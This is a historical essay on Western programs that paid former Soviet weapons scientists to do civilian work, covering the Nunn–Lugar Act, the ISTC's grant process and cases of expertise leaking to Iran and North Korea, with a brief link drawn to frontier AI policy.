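# Bringing former rivals into joint projects to stop weapons expertise from spreading: the post-Soviet record and its use for AI

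## The Soviet weapons complex after 1991 and the idea of paying for restraint

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left behind the world's largest stocks of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a great many people who knew how to make them. Western governments feared that some of these people, suddenly poor, would sell their knowledge to states such as Iran, Iraq, Libya or North Korea. Over the following years, the United States and its allies paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, gave missile factories commercial launch work and brought Russia into the International Space Station. These are cases of inclusion, which means giving a former rival's scientists, firms or government a paid or equal place in a joint project. One purpose of these programs, and the main purpose of some, was to prevent onward spread, meaning the movement of dangerous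 knowledge from the included country to third states or groups.

### The weapons complexes and the closed cities

The nuclear complex was the biggest. In *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (2002), edited by Sokolski and Riisager, the Harvard scholar Mark Kramer put the Soviet atomic ministry at more than 150 enterprises and 1.1 million employees. Weapons work centered on ten "closed cities", which outsiders could not enter and which did not appear on public Soviet maps. Each city had a code name. The main design laboratories were in Sarov (Arzamas-16) and Snezhinsk (Chelyabinsk-70), and were roughly the equivalents of Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States.

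*Conversion Challenges in Russian Nuclear Cities* (Rumyantsev and Kholodov, 2003) reproduces a US Department of Energy table from 2000 that lists 756,000 residents in the ten cities, 117,700 of whom worked for the ministry's enterprises. (Kramer gives 750,000 as the cities' work force, but this is almost certainly their population.) Far fewer people understood how to design a bomb. Viktor Mikhailov, then head of the Russian nuclear weapons program, said in January 1992 that 2,000 to 3,000 specialists did the most sensitive work, and American intelligence analysts estimated about 2,000.

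The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so officials hid its biological weapons program even from their arms control partners. The West learned the program's full scale from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992, including Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, a pharmaceutical agency that served as cover for weapons work. According to Alibek's figures in Jonathan Tucker's 1999 article *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the program employed about 70,000 scientists and technicians across several ministries. Biopreparat had 40,000 of them, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. By 1987 the agency could produce 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to.

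The chemical complex had fewer staff, perhaps ten thousand scientists by Kramer's estimate, but it had produced 40,000 metric tons of munitions at 24 sites. The missile builders worked at design bureaus and plants in places like Miass, Votkinsk and Korolev in Russia, and at others in Ukraine. They are harder to count because estimates tend to include them in a total for all weapons of mass destruction. Glenn Schweitzer, a former director of the main research-funding center for these scientists, estimated that around 60,000 aerospace, nuclear, chemical and biological specialists had developed the weapons and their delivery systems.

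### After the state stopped buying

Before 1991, people in the weapons complex lived well by Soviet standards. *Swords into Market Shares* (2000), from the National Academies, describes the incentives for moving to a remote science city: better consumer goods, better schools for their children, and medals.

In January 1992, just after consumer prices had tripled, the new Russian government won approval for a first-quarter budget that cut arms purchases by 87 percent, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Russia Slashes Defense Budget* (1992). That cut was only planned, but Kramer puts the actual fall in conventional weapons procurement at 85 to 90 percent.

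Nuclear weapons plants did better than tank factories at keeping staff. Kramer counts 125,000 to 130,000 people still there in early 2001, compared with 150,000 to 160,000 in Soviet times. But the government did not pay them reliably. *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the results. Staff at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 went two months without wages in the spring of 1993 and held protest rallies. Scientists were told to grow vegetables to supplement their food. A Doctor of Sciences, a rank several years of research beyond a Western PhD, earned less than a railroad conductor. The biological institutes shed people instead, and the one at Obolensk lost 54 percent of its staff between 1990 and 1996.

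The best inside account is a 1999 survey of five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises, published in Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001). In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent of employees earned less than $50 a month, and 58 percent of the experts had taken second jobs. At the missile enterprises, 28 percent had second jobs, and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex. The wages were low in dollars partly because the ruble had collapsed in August 1998.

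Pay in the nuclear industry had recovered by 2002, when the average wage was $233 a month, according to Rumyantsev and Kholodov, and the average Russian income was $146. Acute need therefore lasted about ten years, which matters for any policy that works by meeting need.

### Export rules and dual-use technology

Governments already used export controls to limit the spread of weapons. For missiles, the main instrument was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrialized countries founded in 1987 and which now has 35 members. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, its guidelines restrict exports of missiles that can carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometers, along with related technology. The regime has no treaty behind it, and its members describe it as an informal political understanding. In the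 early 1990s, American law gave it force by requiring sanctions for transfers that broke its rules, even by a country that had never agreed to them. Russia was not yet a member but had promised to comply.

Controls of this kind run into the problem of dual-use technology, meaning items or knowledge with an innocent commercial use and a weapons use as well. Rockets are the plainest case. The technology in a satellite launcher is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile, according to the MTCR's own guide, *Missile Technology Control Regime*. Biology has the same trouble. Tucker tells of a Russian delegation that agreed in 1995 to sell Iraq a 5,000-liter fermentation vessel. The Iraqis said it was for making animal feed. Before the 1991 Gulf War they had used a similar feed plant to grow anthrax and botulinum toxin. (Nobody has established whether the Russians ever delivered the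 vessel.)

A second weakness is that licensing can stop a crate at the border but misses an engineer who answers foreign clients' questions by e-mail, because he never applies for a license. Tucker called this "moonlighting by modem". It is a form of brain drain, which includes both specialists who emigrate and those who work for foreign clients without leaving their country.

### The Nunn–Lugar Act

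The American response began with a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, which let the president move up to $400 million out of the defense budget to help destroy Soviet weapons. Congress passed it as one title of the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which otherwise dealt mostly with transferring surplus tanks to NATO allies. The act became law on December 12, 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

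Congress listed the transfer of "weapons know-how" abroad among the dangers in its findings, but the program it authorized provided nothing for the people who had that know-how. Congress limited the money to destroying weapons, transporting, storing and guarding them before their destruction, and setting up safeguards against their spread.

The money also came with conditions. The president had to certify that the recipient was committed to six things: spending substantial sums of its own on dismantlement, forgoing excessive military modernization, not reusing the nuclear components of destroyed weapons in new ones, letting Americans verify the destruction, keeping arms control agreements, and respecting human rights. These conditions deal mostly with the recipient's arsenal and its behavior at home. None refers to sales of missile or nuclear technology to third countries, a gap that Congress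 tried to close only years later.

The Former Soviet Union Demilitarization Act of 1992 expanded the Nunn–Lugar programs, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, beyond weapons and materials to include work with people. The programs it permits, now listed in *22 USC 5902*, include preventing the diversion of scientific expertise "to terrorist groups or third countries", converting defense industries to civilian production, and founding science centers where weapons experts could do nonmilitary work. The first of these centers was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow.

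Dismantling weapons is easier to verify than keeping scientists from selling what they know. Inspectors can count scrapped missiles, but no one can confirm that a chemist hasn't sold secrets, and the chemist still has the knowledge after the grant runs out. Turpen (2007), who studied the programs while at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, thought this was why officials kept favoring dismantlement over jobs for weapons scientists. She argued that progress on dismantlement would be easy to reverse if the people who built the weapons had no stable civilian work.

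Spending was slow on both sides. In July 1992 *Russian Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that agencies had not yet tied most of the $400 million to specific projects. By March 1994 Congress had authorized $1.2 billion over three years, but the government had committed only $117 million of it.

### The reasoning behind inclusion

The case for paying weapons specialists rests on four assumptions, any of which can be wrong: specialists lack income, foreign buyers offer it, legitimate work removes the need to sell their expertise, and continued access to that work, with its money and contacts, gives them a reason to keep behaving well. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* made roughly this argument, and conceded that a small number of scientists would go to outlaw states anyway.

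Lack of income was the main motive for leaving. Kramer reports that 85 percent of the surveyed specialists who wanted to work abroad gave economic reasons. The other 15 percent wanted to go for professional reasons, and a modest stipend does little for someone who misses the work itself.

Tucker cites press reports that Iran offered former Soviet germ-weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, at a time when senior people in Russia were owed salaries averaging $100. Most of those approached refused, and the mass exodus that Western officials had predicted never came, though the Russian scientists themselves said at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. In biology, five people may be enough to do great harm. But if nearly everyone would have stayed home anyway, the West was paying for restraint it would have had for free. There is no easy way to observe what would have happened without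 the program.

Legitimate work could not match offers like Tehran's on pay. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1994 that $300 to $400 a month would give a scientist in the former Soviet Union a livable salary. A grant of that size can remove desperation, but it does not stop the recipient from taking foreign money as well, unless the funders can see how the person spends the rest of the week.

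Continued access discourages sales only if the people who benefit from it also decide whether to sell. Often they were different people. A grant may well keep a physicist in Snezhinsk honest, but it gives the funder very little leverage over a minister in Moscow. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, wrote in Sokolski and Riisager's volume that the three main American-backed employment programs had not stopped senior officials of the Russian atomic ministry and its institutes from giving Iran nuclear weapons-related help. He still thought the programs were useful and cost-effective.

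### Onward spread and the partner's own gain

People who argue about these programs often mix up two worries. One is that weapons knowledge will spread from the partner country to others. The other is that the joint project will leave the partner country with better weapons, or with a weapons industry it could not otherwise have afforded.

The Office of Technology Assessment distinguished China's own gain from the spread of weapons technology to other countries when it looked at reports that China was hiring Russian missile experts in large numbers. China might use Russian designs to put several warheads on one missile. It might also pass Russian technology to other countries, as it had reportedly passed nuclear weapon technology to Pakistan in the 1980s.

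Russia already knew how to build everything in question, so critics who worried about what it stood to gain feared that Western money would hold its weapons teams together. The working group behind Sokolski and Riisager's volume noted concerns that poor monitoring had, in some cases, let American aid help maintain Russia's weapons capabilities. Some conservative members of Congress said the same about joint research on dangerous germs. Anne Harrington, who coordinated the work at the State Department, answered that Russia would study those germs with or without American money, and Tucker adds that joint projects got American scientists into laboratories that had once been top secret. The access Tucker describes is a decent answer on transparency, but the objection isn't fully answered, because a team that stays in Russia on a Western stipend remains intact.

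A measure that reduces a country's capacity to make weapons can also increase the risk that weapons knowledge spreads. Cochran proposed a fund that would pay 32,000 Russian nuclear workers to retire early, at about $150 million a year, with no research project attached. That would shrink Russia's capacity to make weapons. But Rumyantsev and Kholodov, writing from Snezhinsk, thought retired specialists might pose a greater risk of spreading knowledge than working ones, since they keep their expertise but lose their salary. Anyone designing such a program has to decide which of the two dangers it is meant to reduce.

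### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Congress passes the Nunn–Lugar Act; the Soviet Union dissolves |
| 1992 | The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia sign the agreement to found the ISTC; Congress extends the Nunn–Lugar programs to weapons scientists |
| 1993 | The United States brings Russia into its space station project |
| 1994 | The ISTC opens; the US Department of Energy starts Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which seeks commercial work for weapons scientists |
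| 1995 | Russia joins the MTCR |
| 1998 | The ruble collapses; the Department of Energy launches a jobs program for the ten closed nuclear cities |
| 2000 | Congress passes the Iran Nonproliferation Act, which ties space station payments to Russian conduct |
| 2002 | The other members of the G8 group of large economies pledge to match $10 billion of American threat reduction money over ten years |
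| 2011 | The US space shuttle retires, and American astronauts depend on Russian Soyuz capsules until 2020 |
| 2013 | A narrower agreement replaces the original Nunn–Lugar accord with Russia |
| 2014 | Russia annexes Crimea, and cooperation shrinks further |
| 2015 | Russia leaves the ISTC |
| 2022–2026 | After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments cut most remaining scientific ties; work on the space station continues |

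People now look to this record for guidance on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because specialists in rival states have know-how that could spread further. Governments must again choose between excluding these specialists and working with them.

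## Finding out who could spread weapons knowledge, and by what route

A government that wants to pay weapons specialists to stay put first has to know who they are, and in early 1992 Western governments mostly didn't. The CIA had begun listing top Soviet atomic scientists, according to the Heritage Foundation, but The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) explains that Cold War habits still ruled out programs for named individuals. Officials instead had to guess how many specialists there were, and their guesses ranged from 500 to about a million.

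### How many people held critical knowledge

The lowest figure circulating in Washington in the early 1990s was 500 scientists. Glenn Schweitzer's book for the National Academies breaks it down into 200 nuclear scientists, 200 rocket scientists and 100 chemical and biological scientists. The American experts who defended numbers like these were thinking of people who could lead a weapons program.

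Estimates for the nuclear complex alone depended on which skill was being counted. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the Senate in January 1992 that nearly a million people were involved in producing nuclear weapons, but that only 1,000 or 2,000 could design one. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, also counted people experienced in making plutonium or enriching uranium, and put their number at 3,000 to 5,000. In November 1992 the minister Archie Hamilton gave Parliament the British government's figures, printed in Hansard (1992), of 10,000 to 15,000 scientists with some knowledge of nuclear weapons production, including 2,000 to 3,000 with access to the most sensitive information. The estimates of how many people knew the real design secrets all fall between 1,000 and 3,000, and the totals differ mainly in how much production know-how they include.

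Schweitzer thought Washington's estimate of 500 was "grossly off the mark". His own estimate of 60,000 covered everyone with years of hands-on experience of real weapons. Half of them had worked in aerospace, a third on nuclear weapons and the rest on chemical and biological ones. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) gives a similar total, with a core of 10,000 to 20,000 and another 40,000 to 50,000 whose knowledge could interest a rogue state. But it doesn't independently confirm Schweitzer's estimate, because the Council got its numbers from the ISTC, and specifically from Schweitzer, who had been the center's executive director. The ISTC also had some reason to estimate high, since it paid weapons scientists.

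His argument for the wider definition is still good. Most countries that wanted these weapons already had capable scientists to lead the work, many of them trained at elite Western universities. They lacked people who could fill in particular technical details, and above all engineers and technicians who had turned a design into a working weapon. Schweitzer describes a former bioweapons laboratory near Moscow where engineers had built very good nozzles for infecting rats and mice with a fine bacterial spray. Producing such a spray is also one of the main difficulties in attacking a city with bacteria. None of those engineers would have appeared on a list of 100 leading chemical and biological scientists. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), at the RAND Corporation, widened the definition further to include retirees and key administrative and support staff.

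The choice of definition decides what kind of program is possible. Suppose a funder pays everyone in the target group $400 a month, the upper end of what the Office of Technology Assessment considered a livable salary:

| Who counts | People | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Those able to lead a weapons program | 500 | $2.4 million |
| Those with hands-on experience of real weapons | 60,000 | $288 million |
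| Everyone who worked in the weapons complex | 1,000,000 | $4.8 billion |

Congress's first Nunn–Lugar authorization was $400 million for the entire program. Salaries for the first group would have taken a very small share of that. Salaries for the second group would have taken 72 percent of it every year, and salaries for the third would have required twelve times the full amount.

Schweitzer guessed that of the 60,000 people in the middle estimate, a third were still doing weapons work, a third had retired or gone into business, and a third were in their laboratories looking for civilian uses for their skills. A program that works through laboratories can most easily find the last 20,000, at a cost of $96 million a year. The 20,000 who retired or went into business are harder to reach because they no longer have an institute director who could put them forward for a grant or notice who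 is calling them.

### Whether officials inflated the danger

Some of the alarm was meant to win funding. Viktor Mikhailov, then a deputy minister in the atomic ministry, warned of "hundreds of big and small Chernobyls". The Heritage Foundation called this deliberate hype, saying that Mikhailov wanted his ministry to have sole control of the $400 million and had admitted as much to an American reporter. He exaggerated the danger from accidents and stockpiles, but his count of the specialists who did the most sensitive work was no higher than the British one.

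Newspapers exaggerated the exodus far more. Chelyshev (1994), in *'Brain Drain' Threatens Nations' Scientific Heritage*, repeated Moscow press reports that 70,000 to 90,000 scientists and academics left Russia in 1993, either for good or on foreign contracts. According to the National Research Council, Russia's official statistics center counted slightly over 2,000 emigrants a year from the whole science sector between 1990 and 1993, and called the origin of the sensational figures "a mystery". Temporary contracts don't explain the difference. Schweitzer cites a count of 4,084 Russian researchers on long assignments abroad in 1996, and adding all of them to a year's emigrants gives about 6,000 people.

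James Woolsey, Gates's successor at the CIA, described the black market similarly in testimony to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1993). Most reports of transfers out of the former Soviet Union appeared to be "scams, hoaxes, or exaggerations", though a few transfers of sensitive technology had taken place. The agency did not believe that anyone had sold nuclear weapons design information to a foreign state.

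Mizin (1998), in *Russia's Missile Industry and U.S. Nonproliferation Options*, argued that a few Russians in Iran or Libya would make little difference, because a long-range missile program needs factories, test sites and huge investment as well as experts. He conceded that experts in guidance or heat shielding could help a buyer build missiles sooner. Mizin wrote in a personal capacity, but he was a lawyer in the Russian Foreign Ministry, which would have welcomed a reassuring conclusion.

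The usual reply to the sceptics was that a few sales could do great damage even if the average risk was low. Mizin's objection needs a different answer, which is that its strength depends on the buyer. It is strong for Libya but weak for North Korea, which in 1992 was already building and exporting Scud missiles, and which tried to hire people from the bureau that had designed the Scud.

### Emigration: the engineers from Miass

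The Makeyev Design Bureau in Miass, in the Urals, developed Russia's submarine-launched missiles as well as the Scud. In February 1992 a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov began recruiting there, offering $1,500 to $4,000 a month for work abroad. Rubtsov posed as a government official but was working for North Korea, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*. At least 60 specialists eventually became involved. Ten of them flew to North Korea in August to check that the offer was genuine.

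On October 15, Russian police stopped 32 of the engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. They stopped a second group on November 5, bringing the total to 64. The authorities held the first group for two months at a rest house near Moscow and then let them go home to Miass. Deputy Foreign Minister Georgy Kunadze threatened to suspend diplomatic relations with North Korea. In January 1993, North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists.

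Accounts of the episode differ on the details. Mizin dates the first interception to December 1992, and a *Washington Post* story reprinted as IOL's *Russian documents show designs similar to North Korean missiles* puts the arrests in the summer of 1993, when a joint venture between Makeyev and American investors was faltering. The October date is the most likely, because the chronology relies on news reports from the following winter. (The same chronology lists 36 nuclear physicists stopped on their way to North Korea. That story is shakier, since one of the airports named in it reportedly had no scheduled flights there.)

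Police and diplomats stopped the engineers before the ISTC had opened. The arrests did not settle whether North Korea got its help some other way. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* recounts that experts were divided on whether Russian assistance ended in the early 1990s. Schiller (2019), in *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program*, studied launches, images and designs and concluded that Russian engineers appear to have supported the program directly.

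### Foreign clients and civilian contracts

Selling knowledge from home is less conspicuous than emigrating, which most people don't want to do. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet from the Sun Shine Industrial Company, a Hong Kong firm with a history of arranging arms shipments to China. The firm claimed to have "detailed files of hundreds" of former Soviet rocket, missile and nuclear weapons experts willing to work abroad. He never learned whether anyone hired them. According to press reports from the same year, collected in the Wisconsin Project's *Russia Transfer of Missiles, Missile Technology and Submarines Reported by the Press*, Russian defense laboratories were supplying China with weapon designs and mathematical modeling. There were also reports of Chinese institutions recruiting retired specialists in the Urals.

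Sometimes specialists approached potential buyers themselves. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the bioweapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese Embassy in Moscow. In May 1993 he offered them to the president of Kalmykia, a republic inside Russia. Neither replied, according to Tucker's article in Issues in Science and Technology. One case proves little, but it suggests that even a senior bioweapons scientist could not count on finding an interested buyer.

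Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for almost thirty years at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory, did find a customer. He specialized in using explosions to create very high pressures. Such explosions can make nanodiamonds, microscopic diamonds used in industry for purposes such as polishing. Explosions directed inward can also set off a nuclear bomb by crushing its core. In 1995 he contacted the Iranian embassy to offer his expertise in making diamonds, and later signed a contract with an Iranian official, Syed Abbas Shahmoradi.

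In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives and the instruments to monitor it. The United States Institute of Peace's *Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?* identifies the expert as Vyacheslav Danilenko. The news agency IPS objected that he had worked only on nanodiamonds from the start of his career, but this is hard to believe. Gorwitz's *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background Research and Proliferation Concerns* uses published sources to tie him to converging explosions and diagnostic systems that were vital to Soviet weapons. Speaking to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, Danilenko called the IAEA's description "black PR" but did not deny that his old work was highly classified or that he had lectured to Iranians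 on detonation.

Danilenko's intent is much less clear. Critics pointed out that Shahmoradi was at Sharif University of Technology in late 1995 and only later took over the center that the IAEA links to weapons research, according to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011). Danilenko may well have thought the work was only about diamonds. The funder of a program faces the same difficulty either way, because a contract for civilian work with someone who has a real civilian specialty can also transfer weapons knowledge.

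### Teaching foreign students

*Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (Parrish and Robinson, 2000), a survey of American programs, draws attention to "brain drain through training", in which a country could send its own students to learn from a Russian missile engineer instead of hiring one. Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg ran a program for Iranian students, and the United States protested repeatedly that they were learning missile technology. Russia's Federal Security Service closed the program in July 1998 on national security grounds.

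Western sources made the same accusation against the Bauman technical university in Moscow. Colleagues of the two researchers spoke to faculty there in September 1999 and found their grasp of nonproliferation issues weak. The teachers may not have thought they were doing anything wrong. Their universities also needed the money. Schweitzer notes that Russian universities were recruiting more foreign students and charging them full tuition, whereas the Soviet Union had taught many foreign students for free.

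### Contracts signed by an institute

An institute can sell its staff's knowledge without any of them acting against its wishes. In 1998, according to the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant*, the director of the All-Russia Scientific Research Institute of Phytopathology led a delegation to Tehran and gave the Iranians information on using plant diseases to destroy crops. But Valeriy Lipkin, deputy director of the Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, told reporters that his institute had turned down tempting Iranian proposals the year before. The Federal Security Service admitted in 1998 that two firms specializing in air-defense missiles had sent employees to work in Iran with falsified papers.

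Mizin tried to predict which missile firms would spread weapons knowledge. He sorted them into "leaders" with large foreign contracts, "aspirants" still hoping for some, and "pariahs" with neither foreign partners nor domestic orders. He expected the danger to come from pariahs such as NPO Trud and NPO Polyus, both accused of trying to sell missile parts to Iran. He thought managers of the leading firms were highly unlikely to sell know-how to buyers like Iran.

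Parrish and Robinson list Energomash, which Mizin counts among the leaders, as one of the firms that Iraqi agents negotiated with over missile technology in 1994 and 1995. But Energomash became a leader only after those talks. It was facing closure until it won a billion-dollar American engine order in January 1996. If anything, this supports Mizin's view that a firm's order book matters more than its reputation. It also means that a list of risky firms goes out of date quickly.

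### Sales approved by the state

Sometimes the seller was the government, or had its permission. Woolsey told senators in 1993 that Russia had already sold India rocket engine technology in breach of MTCR guidelines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia as Rogue Proliferator* treats the spread of weapons technology as deliberate Russian policy, but Mizin claimed that Moscow had not knowingly approved a major prohibited missile export since it introduced its own control rules.

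Both positions are too simple. Schweitzer thought that the security services guarded secrets reliably until officials decided the price was right and reclassified the information. The authorities also tolerated at least one transfer after the fact, prosecuting no one when missile gyroscopes from Russia went to Iraq in 1995. This makes it hard to distinguish a firm's misconduct from state policy, a problem that became urgent over missile aid to Iran.

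### What a salary can close

Paying weapons experts a salary works best for preventing emigration. An expert from a Russian defense firm blamed low wages for the Miass engineers' attempt to leave, and a program can raise wages. The pay doesn't have to match the foreign offer. ISTC grants were worth about $400 to $700 a month, well below what Rubtsov had promised, but recipients could stay at home. Tucker thought few Russians wanted to leave family and friends for an alien culture, even for more money. Experts with a political motive are harder to dissuade with money. Mizin met designers who felt that the new government had betrayed them, and he thought some would gladly help former Soviet clients resist the United States.

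A salary is less effective at preventing scientists from working for foreign clients. Parrish and Robinson warned that a scientist on an American-funded project might also be working on a weapons program. Retired specialists would need a pension or an offer of work that reached them outside the institutes.

Grants to individual researchers do little to stop weapons knowledge from spreading through teaching or institute contracts. The American programs had not targeted technical universities, so Parrish and Robinson recommended courses there on nonproliferation and export controls. Mizin wanted commercial space projects for the firms with the fewest connections, because an institute director with unpaid bills needs orders for the whole institute.

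Paying scientists a salary cannot stop sales that the state has approved. Schweitzer found that threats to withdraw the aid, the obvious alternative, did not intimidate Russian organizations, which compared what each foreign partner would pay.

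## Paying weapons scientists to do civilian research at home

The ISTC in Moscow was the main Western program for paying weapons scientists. It offered them a daily wage for civilian research in their own institutes, so they could earn a living without emigrating or changing employer. Most grants covered only part of a scientist's time, so recipients could spend the rest on other work, including weapons work.

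### Founding the ISTC

Germany proposed an international program for Soviet weapons scientists in 1991, and in February 1992 Germany, the United States and Russia jointly proposed the ISTC. The European Community soon took Germany's place, and Japan joined. According to the National Research Council, the four parties signed the founding agreement in Moscow on November 27, 1992.

The center did not open until March 1994. *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (Alessi and Lehman, 1998) attributes the delay partly to the need to translate the agreement into every official language of the Community. Both writers are sympathetic witnesses, since Alessi was the first American on the center's governing board and Lehman was its chairman. By the time the translations were finished, President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were in open conflict. As many as five parliamentary committees debated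 the agreement. Opponents said that diplomatic immunity would give the center's foreign staff a license to spy, and that its auditors would get into highly sensitive sites.

Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in September 1993, and in December the four parties signed a protocol that let the center start work without ratification. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, the agreement came into force provisionally on March 2, 1994, pending approval by the new parliament, the Duma. The Duma still had not approved it four years later.

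The nuclear laboratories owed their staff back wages in spring 1993, during the fifteen months between signing and opening. Schweitzer, the first executive director, spent those months hiring staff and preparing projects in offices that the Russian atomic ministry provided. This preparation allowed the board to approve projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting.

By mid-1998 the ISTC had funded 593 projects worth nearly $175 million, involving 21,000 scientists and engineers at almost 300 institutes. By March 2001 project funding had reached $283 million, of which the United States supplied about 45 percent, the European Union 35 percent and Japan 13 percent. Most of the early money went to nuclear specialists. In 1995 they made up 63 percent of the experts on ISTC projects, while biological and chemical weapons specialists together made up 7 percent, which the National Research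 Council considered too few for the threat they posed.

### From proposal to payment

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) gives the fullest account of how a grant worked, based on an audit of 35 projects at nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine. A team of scientists first wrote a proposal that listed its members and their weapons experience. Their institute sent it to the national government, which had to consent before the center could consider it. The government also certified that the people listed had dangerous expertise. The US State Department had no independent way to check this, and a government that wanted more foreign money had an obvious reason to overstate its scientists' expertise.

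In *Doomed to Cooperate*, a collection of first-hand accounts, a Russian participant who vetted projects at the ISTC recalls being able to tell immediately which ones were possible. Governments approved most proposals. But four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defense never submitted any, so the program could not reach their scientists.

The center checked each proposal and sent it to the funders, who reviewed it separately. The United States received about 1,000 proposals a year from the Moscow center and its sister center in Ukraine. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments looked for conflicts with American policy, such as an institute's work with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. Two or three American specialists judged the science. The reviewers normally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half the team. The officials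 also asked whether the work could help anyone build weapons. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.

Many good proposals went unfunded. Before the Moscow board's meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31. A weak proposal from an institute that worried US officials could be funded ahead of a stronger one from elsewhere, which makes sense if the purpose is to keep scientists occupied.

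The funders then met on the governing board. Each funder chose which projects to pay for with its own money. But the board worked by consensus, so the United States also had to take a position on projects that only Europe or Japan would fund. After the board approved a project, the center's staff and the scientists settled a detailed work plan and budget in a project agreement. The State Department sometimes insisted on changes at this stage, such as adding an American collaborator or more trips to the West.

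Every quarter the institute sent the center financial and technical reports. After checking the finances, the center paid the scientists tax-free, directly into their personal bank accounts. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day around 2000, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The institute got no more than 10 percent of the project's cost for overheads such as heat and electricity.

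### Collaborators and auditors

Each American-funded project had a collaborator from the United States or another Western country. ISTC's guidance, *Role of Foreign Collaborators*, lists their purposes, which include steering results toward commercial use and bringing former weapons scientists into international science. But many collaborators did little. ISTC grants could not pay for Westerners to travel to Russia, and researchers at three institutes complained to the National Research Council that the Americans who had enthusiastically backed their proposals barely took part. Some collaborators seem to have made only one short visit a year. This was a weakness because the Council believed that scientists with more Western contacts were less likely to accept offers from hostile governments.

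The center's staff, mostly Russians and Ukrainians, spent at least one day at the institute during each project. They interviewed scientists confidentially, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at results. They had to give 20 to 35 days' notice, which left the institute time to hide problems. The US Defense Department's contract auditors also did 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. On 44 of these they brought technical experts, who could judge from logbooks whether the work matched the hours claimed.

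Most of the problems they found were small. The worst case officials in Ukraine could recall was a scientist who had charged for time spent in the hospital, and he paid the money back. At one Russian institute, some scientists could not show that they had worked the hours they claimed, and the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the institute fixed the problem. Access was harder in the closed cities. Some equipment at Arzamas-16 was in classified areas, and Russian officials worried that center staff from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for secrets.

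### An average project in numbers

One team at Arzamas-16 used a laser to find leaks in gas pipelines, with the gas company Gazprom in mind as a customer. Suppose a project like this had the average ISTC budget, which Alessi and Lehman put at roughly $320,000 over 30 months. Overhead could take up to 10 percent, and most of the rest went on pay. If equipment, materials and travel took 20 percent, the budget would look like this:

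| Item | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Institute overhead | 10% | $32,000 |
| Equipment, materials and travel | 20% | $64,000 |
| Pay | 70% | $224,000 |

At the senior rate of $21 a day, $224,000 pays for about 10,700 days of work. The centers counted 220 days a year as full-time, or 550 days over 30 months, so the project could employ 19 people full-time or 39 half-time. A real team would be somewhat larger, assuming junior scientists and technicians earned less.

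Someone working half-time on a grant would earn $2,310 a year, while an average Russian worker, at $4 a day, would earn $880 for a full 220 days. Half-time grant pay was therefore high by Russian standards, but it came to only about $190 a month, well below the $300 to $400 that the Office of Technology Assessment had considered livable in 1994. Most participants needed another income, and their institute was the obvious place to get it.

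The actual figures were even lower. The National Research Council concluded from its interviews in the mid-1990s that grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average. But GAO found from the centers' records that three-quarters of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 worked 100 days or less, and only 207 worked 200 days or more.

### Other programs with different designs

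The United States supported several other programs alongside the ISTC, and they made different choices about whom to pay and for what.

| Program | Who received the money | Time | Type of work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC, Moscow | Individual scientists | Mostly part-time | Mostly research | The US, the EU, Japan and others |
| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine | Individual scientists | Mostly part-time | Mostly research | Mostly the US |
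| IPP | Individual scientists, their institutes and US national laboratories | A supplement to existing salaries | Research with a commercial partner | The US and American companies |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative | US national laboratories and contractors in three closed cities | Mostly part-time at first | Business and community projects | The US |
| Laboratory-to-laboratory exchanges | Weapons laboratories | Alongside weapons work | Joint experiments and computing | The US and Russian governments |

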